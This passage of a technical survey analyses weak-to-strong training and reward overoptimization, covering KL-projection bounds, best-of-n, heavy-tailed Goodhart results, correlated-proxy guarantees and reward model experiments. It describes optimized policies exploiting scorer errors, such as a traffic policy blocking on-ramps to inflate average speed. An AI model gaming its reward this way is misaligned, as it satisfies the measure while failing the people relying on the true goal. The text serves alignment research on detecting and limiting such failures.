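The last term is the misfit between the policy and its target. This is a weak-to-strong guarantee for the direct route, which uses no reward model.

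Adding a third output to the two in the example illustrates this. The third output is worthless, and the scorer correctly gives it 0. The true rewards are then (1, 0, 0) and the weak scores are (0.6, 0.7, 0). The starting policy is uniform and $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the policy cannot tell the second output from the third and must give them equal probability. This class of policies is convex and contains $\pi_r$, because both outputs are equally worthless and equally likely at the start. The tied policy is optimized as if each of the two outputs had their average weak score, 0.35.

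| Policy | First output (good) | Second output (overrated) | Third output | Distance from $\pi_r$ | True reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.098 | 0.333 |
| Reweighted policy $\pi_w$ | 27% | 73% | 0.1% | 1.313 | 0.218 |
| Tied policy $\hat\pi$ | 86% | 7% | 7% | 0.151 | 0.800 |
| True optimum $\pi_r$ | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0 | 0.890 |

The misfit is 1.162, and 1.313 − 1.162 is 0.151, so the inequality holds with equality. An unrestricted policy does worse than no optimization, while the tied policy recovers most of the available value. The tied policy cannot express the scorer's mistaken preference for the second output, so that mistake does it little harm.

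Yao and colleagues also give an identity for the gain that needs neither convexity nor realizability. Applied to policies, the gain is the average of $\log(\hat\pi/\pi_w)$ over outputs drawn from $\pi_r$. In the example, nearly all of those outputs are the first one, for which the log ratio is $\log(0.859/0.269) = 1.16$. The two assumptions make the gain positive; the identity alone does not determine its sign.

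The guarantee also has the two policies in the wrong order to cover reward. It bounds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\Vert\hat\pi)$, but the policy loses $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_r)$ in penalized true reward. The first can fall while the second rises. Take true rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and weak scores (0.5, 0.9, 0), with the same uniform start and $\beta$ as before. Let the class contain all mixtures of $\pi_r$ and a policy that produces the second output 80% of the time and the third 20%. Compared with unrestricted optimization, optimizing within this class lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\Vert\hat\pi)$ from 2.36 to 1.15, as the theorem guarantees. But it also lowers the penalized true reward from 0.80 to 0.72, because the restricted policy produces the third output 17% of the time and the unrestricted one almost never does.

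### When the policy can represent the scorer's mistakes

The inequality guarantees no gain if the class contains $\pi_w$, because the projection of $\pi_w$ is then $\pi_w$ and both the misfit and the gain are zero. In the three-output example, a policy that can distinguish the second output from the third produces the overrated one 73% of the time.

A stronger model can represent more policies, so it is more likely to be able to represent $\pi_w$, which weakens the guarantee in this setting. It is also more likely to meet the other condition, that the class contains $\pi_r$. But a model that can reweight its outputs by a subtle true reward can probably also reweight them by a crude weak score. Only a class that contains $\pi_r$ but not $\pi_w$ gains anything, and finetuning all the weights of a large language model is unlikely to produce such a class.

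Limits on a model's weights don't restrict best-of-n, because it selects outputs instead of training a model. Khalaf and colleagues study a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one. When scores are uniformly distributed, this variant's divergence from the starting policy is at most 0.007 greater than that of the unrestricted optimum with the same average score. It therefore reproduces that optimum almost perfectly, including the scorer's mistakes.

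The convexity assumption is as hard to meet for policies as for classifiers. Here it requires that if two policies are in the class, so is any policy that follows one with some probability and the other otherwise. A single language model generally cannot reproduce such a mixture exactly.

The gain can also vanish in on-policy distillation, where the student writes outputs and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in them. If the mismatch is measured by reverse KL, this is again a projection, here of the weak teacher's policy onto the policies the student can represent. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) observes that with a weak teacher the optimum of such objectives is the weak policy itself or a target derived from it. Its method uses the change that training made to the weak policy only to rescale the student's policy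 gradient, not as a target. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that supervision with the weak model's labels or distribution limits the student to near the weak model's performance.

The second method relies on the formula for $\pi_w$, which can be rearranged as $\beta\log(\pi_w/\pi_0) = w - \beta\log Z_w$. The log-ratio between the weak model after reinforcement learning and before it, multiplied by $\beta$, therefore equals the reward up to a constant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* uses this log-ratio as a reward for a stronger student, computed on the student's own outputs.

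A strong policy that reaches $\pi_w$ exactly can still outperform the weak model, because $\pi_w$ multiplies the weak score by the strong model's starting probabilities, which may already favour good answers. In the 1%-30%-69% example, best-of-10 raises the success rate from 30% to 88% without correcting any of the scorer's errors. A strong policy beating its weak supervisor therefore does not show that the policy corrected the supervisor. To test for correction, a researcher would have to compare the policy with $\pi_w$, or with a good approximation such as best-of-n.

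It is less clear what happens to a policy that comes close to $\pi_w$ without reaching it. The two-sided bound of Yao and colleagues limits the gain to $(\sqrt2/\gamma)\log(1/\gamma)$ times the square root of the remaining KL divergence, where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that a model gives to any answer. In their experiments, which had two possible answers and $\gamma = 0.001$, this factor was already about 9,800. If every possible text counts as an answer, $\gamma$ is so small that the bound permits almost any gain or loss. Zero misfit still means zero gain, but the theory does not quantify how quickly the gain shrinks as the misfit approaches zero.

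### Training a strong reward model first

The strongest argument for the two-stage route is that it can avoid these difficulties by moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model. In the three-output example, suppose a strong reward model must give the second and third outputs the same score. Trained on the weak scores with squared loss, it learns (0.6, 0.35, 0.35). An unrestricted policy optimized against these scores gives the outputs probabilities of 86%, 7% and 7%, the same as the tied policy optimized against the weak scorer. The policy can now be as capable as the developer likes, because the reward model has already removed the mistake in the weak scores.

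The theorems support only the first stage, and the reward model's remaining errors become the targets of the second.

A more accurate scorer can delay the decline without preventing it. Suppose the strong reward model corrects nine tenths of the errors in the 1%-30%-69% example, so that only 0.1% of answers are wrong and top-scored while 69.9% are wrong with low scores. Best-of-n now succeeds with probability $0.999^n - 0.699^n$, which peaks at 98% near n = 16 and is still 90% at n = 100, but falls to 37% at n = 1000. The developer can therefore draw about ten times as many samples before success falls to the same level. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the developer optimizes, and reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can optimize much harder than best-of-1000.

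A student can be more accurate than the weak scorer and still lead to a worse choice. In the earlier example, the student scores two outputs with true values (1, 0) and can only represent 0 on the second. Suppose the weak scorer gives (−0.2, −0.5), which badly underrates the first output but still ranks it above the second. The student learns (−0.2, 0). All the assumptions of the misfit theorem hold, and the squared error falls from 0.845 to 0.72, by exactly the misfit of 0.125. But a policy that maximizes the student's score picks the second output, which is worthless, while a policy that maximizes the weak score picks the first.

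Under the KL argument, optimizing the policy gives no second correction if the policy can express whatever the reward model has learned. This condition is likely to hold, because developers often build both from the same pretrained model or from models of similar size. The optimized policy is then the starting policy reweighted by the reward model's scores, including any errors in them.

The first-stage gain may also not hold on other inputs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains strong reward models on a weak model's preference labels and, as its title indicates, finds that gains on the original kind of data can disappear when the preferences shift. That shift comes from a change of dataset, whereas optimizing a policy for high scores shifts the data toward inputs that the reward model scores too high.

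The inequality for the chosen policy shows what a proof would have to add. Let $s$ be the strong reward model and $\hat\pi$ the policy optimized against it. The penalty terms cancel, so the penalized true reward that $\hat\pi$ loses relative to $\pi_r$ is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r - s] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[s - r].$$

The first-stage theorems bound the error of $s$ averaged over the reference distribution, and neither of these averages uses that distribution. The first is over a fixed policy that does not depend on the reward model's mistakes. The second is over outputs that $\hat\pi$ writes because $s$ rates them highly, and the theorems do not bound how much $s$ overrates those outputs. With a limit on how far $\hat\pi$ has moved from the starting policy, a bound on average error can be extended to these outputs, but the resulting bound loosens as optimization continues.

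## Proofs about optimizing an imperfect score

A bound on average error loosens at a rate that depends on how wrong the scorer can be about outputs the starting policy rarely writes. Several theorems address this directly because they let the policy change. They take the score as given and do not model a student that learns from weak labels, so they are relevant to weak-to-strong training only if they include the strength of the optimizing model.

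### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* splits the score of an output into its true reward and an error, $w = r + x$. The outcome of optimizing $w$ depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. For example, the tail is heavy if this probability shrinks as $t^{-2}$, but light if the error is normally distributed.

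If the score has a heavy tail and a finite mean on the starting policy's outputs, then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof constructs such a policy.

1. Choose a threshold $t$, and let $q$ be the probability that the starting policy writes an output scoring above $t$.
2. Raise the total probability of those outputs from $q$ to $m$, and scale down all other outputs in proportion.
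3. The average score rises by about $m$ times the average score above $t$. The divergence from the starting policy is
$$m\log\frac{m}{q} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-q}.$$

If $m = c/t$ for a constant $c$, the score rises by at least about $c$, and the KL divergence is about $(c/t)\log(1/q)$. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence falls to zero as $t$ grows.

With a tail probability of $t^{-2}$, the average score above $t$ is $2t$, so moving slightly more probability into the tail, $m = t^{-1/2}$, produces a gain of about $2\sqrt t$. The last column gives the largest gain any policy could achieve with the same KL divergence if the tail probability were $e^{-t}$.

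| Threshold $t$ | Probability above $t$ at the start | Probability after the move | Gain in score | KL divergence (nats) | Best gain with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 1% | 200 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.07 |

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. With the exponential tail, giving outputs that score above 10,000 a total probability of 1% would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats and raise the average score by about 100 points.

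The true reward hardly changes. If it has a light tail, the most it can gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does, whether or not the errors are independent of it. For a normally distributed true reward, the gain is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, which is 0.5 in the first row of the table and 0.2 in the second, where the policy's score rises by 2,000 points.

The construction also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. Changing the next-token probabilities can produce any reweighting of finished texts, provided the model can represent the new probabilities.

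The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The paper predicts that ordinary penalized training would more often raise both the score and the divergence, possibly with a gain in true reward. It predicts worse results when developers adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence near a target. This limits the gain in true reward, and the paper argues informally that the policy would end up with little gain. A bounded score rules out this failure, but clipping can introduce a new one. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits and losses has no reason to take huge losses into account.

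### Light-tailed errors

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the paper's conclusion is the opposite. As the penalty coefficient $\beta$ falls to zero, the true reward of the optimized policy grows without limit, as long as the true reward itself has no upper bound. The last step of the printed proof takes this limit to be infinite, which is what the proof sets out to show. Independence gives a more direct argument. The optimum multiplies each output's probability by

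$$e^{w/\beta} = e^{r/\beta}\, e^{x/\beta},$$

so the true reward and the error stay independent after optimization, and the distribution of the true reward shifts as if the scorer made no errors. This needs tails lighter than every exponential. With a tail of $e^{-t}$, the weights have no finite sum once $\beta$ reaches 1, and the penalized problem has no solution.

Errors still increase the KL divergence needed for a given improvement in true reward. Suppose the true reward is normal with variance 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and $\beta = 0.5$. The score rises by 10, of which 2 is true reward, and the KL divergence is 10 nats. With a perfect scorer, the same gain in true reward would require only 2 nats.

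The same split appears when optimization means keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If their tail is instead lighter than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit.

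There is little empirical evidence about which case applies to real reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. A smaller reward model's scores on random tokens also looked roughly normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would make the heavy-tailed strategy work. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and raise its average score by less than 0.03. These measurements cover the scores, not the errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

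### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption for a weak scorer, whose mistakes probably concentrate on particular kinds of output. The paper gives a counterexample showing that light tails are not enough without it. The true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The scorer is therefore right on average at every level of true reward. Yet almost all very high scores come from the middle range, because the noise there spreads more widely than the true reward does. The paper says the average true reward of the highest-scoring outputs approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, since outputs near the top of the range need a smaller error to reach a given score. In either case the true reward stops improving, whereas it would keep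 improving without limit if the errors were independent.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in two cases.

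In the first case the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among outputs scoring above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the true reward and the score. If it is positive on the reference distribution, harder selection keeps raising the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive covariance. Without that assumption the covariance can be negative, but then the score was already negatively correlated with the true reward before any optimization.

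In their other case, the true reward is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large where the true reward is small. If the errors have a tail probability of $t^{-2}$, outputs scoring above 100 have an average true reward of about 1/10,000. With a lighter tail of the same type, such as $t^{-3}$, the average true reward falls faster as the score threshold rises, so the tail alone does not determine how much damage optimization does.

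Dependence may also explain why researchers have measured overoptimization with reward models whose scores look light-tailed, although *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a better search might still find heavy tails.

These theorems are about imperfect scores in general, and none has a variable for the strength of the policy relative to the scorer. Their results depend on how true reward and error are distributed over the starting policy's outputs, and they assume the policy can reach any distribution over those outputs. A stronger model could change the results by having a different starting distribution, but the theorems do not specify how.

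### A small average error

These problems may remain even if a developer trains the reward model until its error is very small. According to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by following the optimized policy instead of the best one.

Let true rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's average absolute error on the starting policy's outputs. Even if $\varepsilon$ is positive but very small, all of the error can come from one rare, worthless output that gets the top score, as in the earlier examples. A policy that maximizes the score without a penalty then always writes that output.

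With a KL penalty, a small enough error does give a guarantee. Neither the policy that maximizes the penalized score nor the one that maximizes the penalized true reward makes any output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. The inequality for the chosen policy then limits the loss in penalized true reward to $2e^{1/\beta}\varepsilon$. This guarantees a loss below 0.1 if the average error is at most 0.018 when $\beta$ is 1, or below about 2 in a million when $\beta$ is 0.1.

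This requirement covers the worst case, but even a small average error can be harmful. Suppose that, before optimization, half of the outputs have both a true reward and a score of 0.5, one in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest are worthless and score 0. The average error is 0.0001. At $\beta = 0.05$, more than 80% of the optimized policy's outputs are worthless. Here too, the model's strength affects the result only through its starting probabilities and the amount of optimization.

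### Errors from too few comparisons

One source of rare but large errors is the way developers fit reward models to people's preferences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reduce RLHF to a choice between a few options, called arms, and assume that people prefer arm $i$ to arm $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}.$$

Three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2, but only one of arm 1 with arm 3. Arm 3 wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. The reward estimate that best fits the data then puts arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1, because arm 3 has no losses in the data. A policy optimized against this estimate picks arm 3, whose true reward is 0.

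Their theorem turns this into a general lower bound. For every sample size above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward model's expected loss exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. A corollary shows that the policy loses a full unit of reward with probability at least 0.09. The proof sets the frequency of the rare comparison so that it appears about once in the dataset. It appears exactly once with probability about 0.37, and the wrong arm then wins with probability 0.27, so the probability of both is about 0.10.

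The problem disappears as the dataset grows if the frequency of each comparison stays fixed, because the estimate then converges to the true reward. Zhu and colleagues also explain why reward models often work best after a single pass through the data. After one gradient step, the estimated reward of an arm depends on its wins minus its losses, so the estimate for an arm with few comparisons stays close to its initial value.

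They compare two remedies.

- Pessimism subtracts a margin that is larger for arms with fewer comparisons. The resulting policy approaches the best one if the best arm appears in a constant share of comparisons and the estimated rewards are bounded.
- Iterative data smoothing gradually replaces each label with the model's own prediction. Frequent comparisons change the model before their labels fade, while the labels of rare comparisons drift towards 50% and have little effect. The process needs a stopping point, because its only stable state is one in which all arms have equal reward.

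In a simulation with unbounded rewards, ordinary fitting and pessimism both led to overoptimization, while smoothing reached the best reward. These results come from a plot of a single run. Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on preferences simulated with a 6-billion-parameter model, which served as the true reward. True reward fell after a few thousand steps of optimization against the ordinary reward models but kept rising with smoothing.

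The errors here come from random variation in the labels, so more data removes them, unlike a weak scorer's systematic mistakes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias could contribute to overoptimization, but their theorem covers only variance. The theorem also has no variable for model strength. In the experiments with neural networks, the policy had 125 million parameters and was never larger than its reward model.

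### A guarantee from the correlation

The results so far mostly explain how optimization can fail. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy, which a developer can use to limit optimization. They observe that people choose a score because it tracks the goal in familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a policy that maximized average speed blocked the on-ramps with its cars, which kept the highway fast and left other cars waiting indefinitely.

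Their condition is that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the starting policy's outputs. The two can differ by any amount on outputs that this policy rarely or never produces. The bound measures the policy's movement by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

Write $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_w$ for the gains in average true reward and average score, each divided by its standard deviation under the starting policy. For any policy that writes only outputs the starting policy can also write,

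$$\Delta_r \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_w - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)}\Big).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Standardize both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. Call them $z_w$ and $z_r$.
2. The difference $z_w - \rho z_r$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$ under the starting policy.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to $\pi$ changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Hence $\Delta_w - \rho\Delta_r \le \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

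In the 1%-30%-69% example, if the three groups of answers score 1, 0.8 and 0, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.964. The table applies the bound to this example's penalized optimum at several values of $\beta$.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct answers | $\chi^2$ | True gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2.2 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
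| 0.05 | 35% | 41 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| none | 0% | 99 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The guarantee rises and falls with the true gain. A developer who knew the correlation could stop optimizing near the right point without seeing any true rewards for the optimized outputs, but estimating the correlation requires some trusted labels on the starting policy's outputs.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their version is

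$$\Delta_r \ge \rho\,\Delta_w - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0) - \Delta_w^2}.$$

In the example, this worst-case gain equals the true gain in every row because, with only three kinds of answer, only two standardized true rewards have the given correlation, and the actual one is the worse of the two. Liu and colleagues train policies against this worst case. They also show how to narrow the set of possible true rewards if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

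The chi-squared divergence matters because KL divergence gives almost no weight to large increases in tiny probabilities. In the heavy-tailed example, $\chi^2$ rises from about 10,000 in the first row to 1,000,000 in the second, while the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.02. The theorem also requires finite variances, and a tail of $t^{-2}$ gives an infinite one. Slightly lighter tails, such as $t^{-3}$, are still heavy but have finite variance, so the bound applies to them.

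Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on KL and chi-squared divergence. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one supplied the score to optimize. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and optimization without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. At the best strength for each penalty, true reward was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs. Those strengths were chosen using the true reward, so a developer without access to it could not choose them the same way.

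In tasks with many steps, small changes to each action can add up to very different situations, so they penalized changes in how often the policy visits each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, this raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward itself. Penalizing changes to individual actions gave no improvement. The two penalties are equivalent for a single written reply.

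The bound rules out a loss but does not guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but the guaranteed gain is never positive. The guaranteed gain is also at most $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This factor is 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9.

A fixed-label result could help here if it showed that a strong reward model correlated better with the true reward than its weak scorer, since that would allow more optimization with the same safety. But a lower squared error does not ensure a higher correlation. In the earlier example where the more accurate student led to the worse choice, the correlation with the truth was 1 for the weak scorer and −1 for the student. The policy's strength does not appear in the theorem. A good starting policy still helps, because if it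 is already close to the best possible, any policy with a positive guaranteed gain is at least as close.

### What happens during training

The guarantees in terms of KL or chi-squared divergence apply to a policy regardless of how it was produced. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path that training takes. They analyse policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that developers normally use for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and a finite list of outputs. The policy is a softmax over a linear function of fixed features, and training follows the exact gradient of the average score in very small steps, without a KL penalty.

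If the features of different outputs are orthogonal and have length 1, the logit of output $y$ (the number that the softmax turns into its probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi_t(y)\,\big(w(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]\big),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at time $t$. An output gains ground if it scores above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if it is already common. Shang and colleagues use this to sort scoring errors by their effect on the true reward.

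| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful | Training can converge on the bad output |
| A bad output that starts out more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | Training can stall near it |
| An output has the wrong score, but one below the starting policy's average | Usually benign, unless the output is the best one | Training moves away from it |
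| An output that the starting policy almost never writes has the wrong score | Benign | It has little influence on the updates |
| A mediocre output that starts out more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial | Training no longer stalls near it |

The last row rests on their main theorem. Training on the true reward can first put nearly all the probability on the mediocre output and then take a very long time to move away from it, because updates become tiny at that point. If the best output starts with probability $p$, moving away takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ units of time. Giving the mediocre output the lowest possible score reduces the total training time to at most the order of $1/p$. The proven ratio between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 3 when $p$ is one in a million.

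The result for improbable outputs seems to contradict the calculation in which one overrated output in 10,000 ruined the policy. The difference is the amount of optimization. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the wrong scores stays within a distance $\delta$ of training on the true reward up to time $T$, if the total starting probability of the wrongly scored outputs is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{D\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

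where $D$ is the largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. With $D = B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 1 in a million at $T = 1$ and 4 in 100 billion at $T = 2$. Training time thus has a role similar to $1/\beta$ in the penalized problem, and the guarantee expires quickly.

The order in which outputs gain probability can still protect a policy from overrated answers for a while. If each group in the 1%-30%-69% example is a single output with its own orthogonal feature, the share of correct answers rises from 30% to about 80% by time 7. The overrated answers are still below 1% then because they started out rare, and they take over only much later. The exact penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ gives them 65% of the probability. A developer who stops training in time could therefore get a good policy even though the score's optimum is bad.

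Shang and colleagues used the categories to adjust ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. Ranking accuracy measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Their version doesn't count a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both.

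Of the theorems about optimization, this analysis comes closest to including the strength of the policy, because the starting probability of the best output is an explicit variable. A stronger model that writes excellent answers more often would spend less time stuck on mediocre ones. But it may also be more likely to write the answers that a weak scorer overrates, which would move those errors out of the benign category. The analysis cannot show which effect is larger, because it treats the scorer's errors as fixed and does not relate them to the ability gap between scorer and policy.

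## Tests of weakly supervised reward models on fixed comparisons

The theorems about fixed labels imply that a strong reward model can be more accurate than the weak scorer that labelled its training data. Researchers test this by measuring how often the reward model prefers the better of two responses to the same prompt, as judged by a trusted label. Guessing would score 50%. This test suits the first stage of the two-stage route but cannot test the second, because nobody wrote or selected the test responses to raise that reward model's score.

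### The first results on chatbot preferences

Burns and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on a private mixture of the datasets OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They replaced each language model's output layer with one that gives each response a single score. The difference between two scores determines the probability that one response is better than the other. The weak scorer and the student each got half of the comparisons, as on the language tasks.

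The student usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when it and its supervisor were fairly close in size. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues listed the reason for this difference as an open question. In their experiments, when the student was much larger than the scorer, the student's accuracy rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once, which suggests that it was learning the scorer's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires correct labels, added about 5 percentage points to the PGR, so this decline explains only a small part of the poor result.

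Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by first finetuning the student to predict the text of the responses in the comparison data, ignoring which ones people had preferred. This step, called generative finetuning, was meant to make the task more prominent in the model's representations. It raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with ideal stopping, it brought the PGR to about 30 to 40%. But some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better text than a developer would have when supervising a superhuman model. Passing labels through models of intermediate size, which had helped on chess puzzles, did not help here.

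They did not optimize any policy against these reward models, so the results concern accuracy alone.

### Preference datasets the student has not seen

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026) reports a similar experiment with open models and adds tests on unfamiliar data. The weak scorers were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and the students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers used six preference datasets in two categories.

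| Category | Dataset | Average length of preferred response (tokens) | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 56 | Human comparisons |
| Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 389 | Graded judgements by several annotators |
| Helpful | UltraFeedback | 275 | Ratings based on GPT-4 |
| Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 38 | Human comparisons |
| Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 82 | Choices of the safer response |
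| Harmless | RAIL | 47 | Several responsible-AI criteria |

For each dataset, the researchers again split the training data between the weak scorer and the student. They tested both models on new comparisons from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category, which neither model had seen. With two model families, this gives 12 tests on the training dataset and 24 on unseen datasets for each training method.

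Their main measure is the student's accuracy minus the weak scorer's accuracy on the same test. They also report PGR, but it becomes meaningless when the ceiling model is barely more accurate than the weak scorer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling model was only 0.08 points more accurate, so a student that beat the weak scorer by 1.23 points had a PGR of 1,537.5%.

According to the accuracy tables, a student plainly finetuned on weak labels beat its scorer in 9 of the 12 home tests, with an average gain of 1.2 points. Its advantage carried over to unseen datasets, where it won 22 of 24 tests, tied one and lost one by 0.04 points, with an average gain of 2.4 points.

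Accuracy often did not carry over to other datasets. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. The weak scorer fell from 74.0% to 53.0%. On Anthropic Helpful, a strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels reached 61.0%, and one trained on correct Anthropic Helpful labels reached 72.6%. The student was 18 points below the latter. The change of dataset accounts for nearly two thirds of this shortfall, and the weak labels account for the rest. Across all 24 tests, the average shortfall was 6.4 points, with 5.2 due to the change of dataset.

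In seven cases a student outperformed its weak supervisor on the training distribution but did worse than it on other distributions. All seven involved one of three methods that modify plain finetuning: the confidence loss from the 2023 experiments; SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons for each judgement and the weak model then chooses the label; and anchoring, the researchers' own method.

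| Student | Home dataset | Gain at home | Unseen dataset | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.36 | Anthropic Harmless | −8.49 |
| Qwen, SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.36 | RAIL | −2.67 |
| Qwen, anchoring | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 |
| Qwen, confidence loss | Anthropic Harmless | +0.05 | PKU-SafeRLHF | −1.72 |
| Qwen, confidence loss | Anthropic Harmless | +0.05 | RAIL | −0.51 |
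| Qwen, confidence loss | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.39 |
| Llama, confidence loss | Anthropic Harmless | +3.26 | RAIL | −0.31 |

The last three losses are no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The paper's title therefore describes some of the modified methods better than it describes plain finetuning.

### Anchoring the student's representations

The researchers suspected that finetuning on a single dataset shifts the strong model's representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes this shift. For each response, the training loss gains a term

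$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the student's final-layer representation of the response's token $t$, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the same representation in a frozen copy of the pretrained model, $T$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the representation vector. The weight $\lambda$ was $10^{-4}$.

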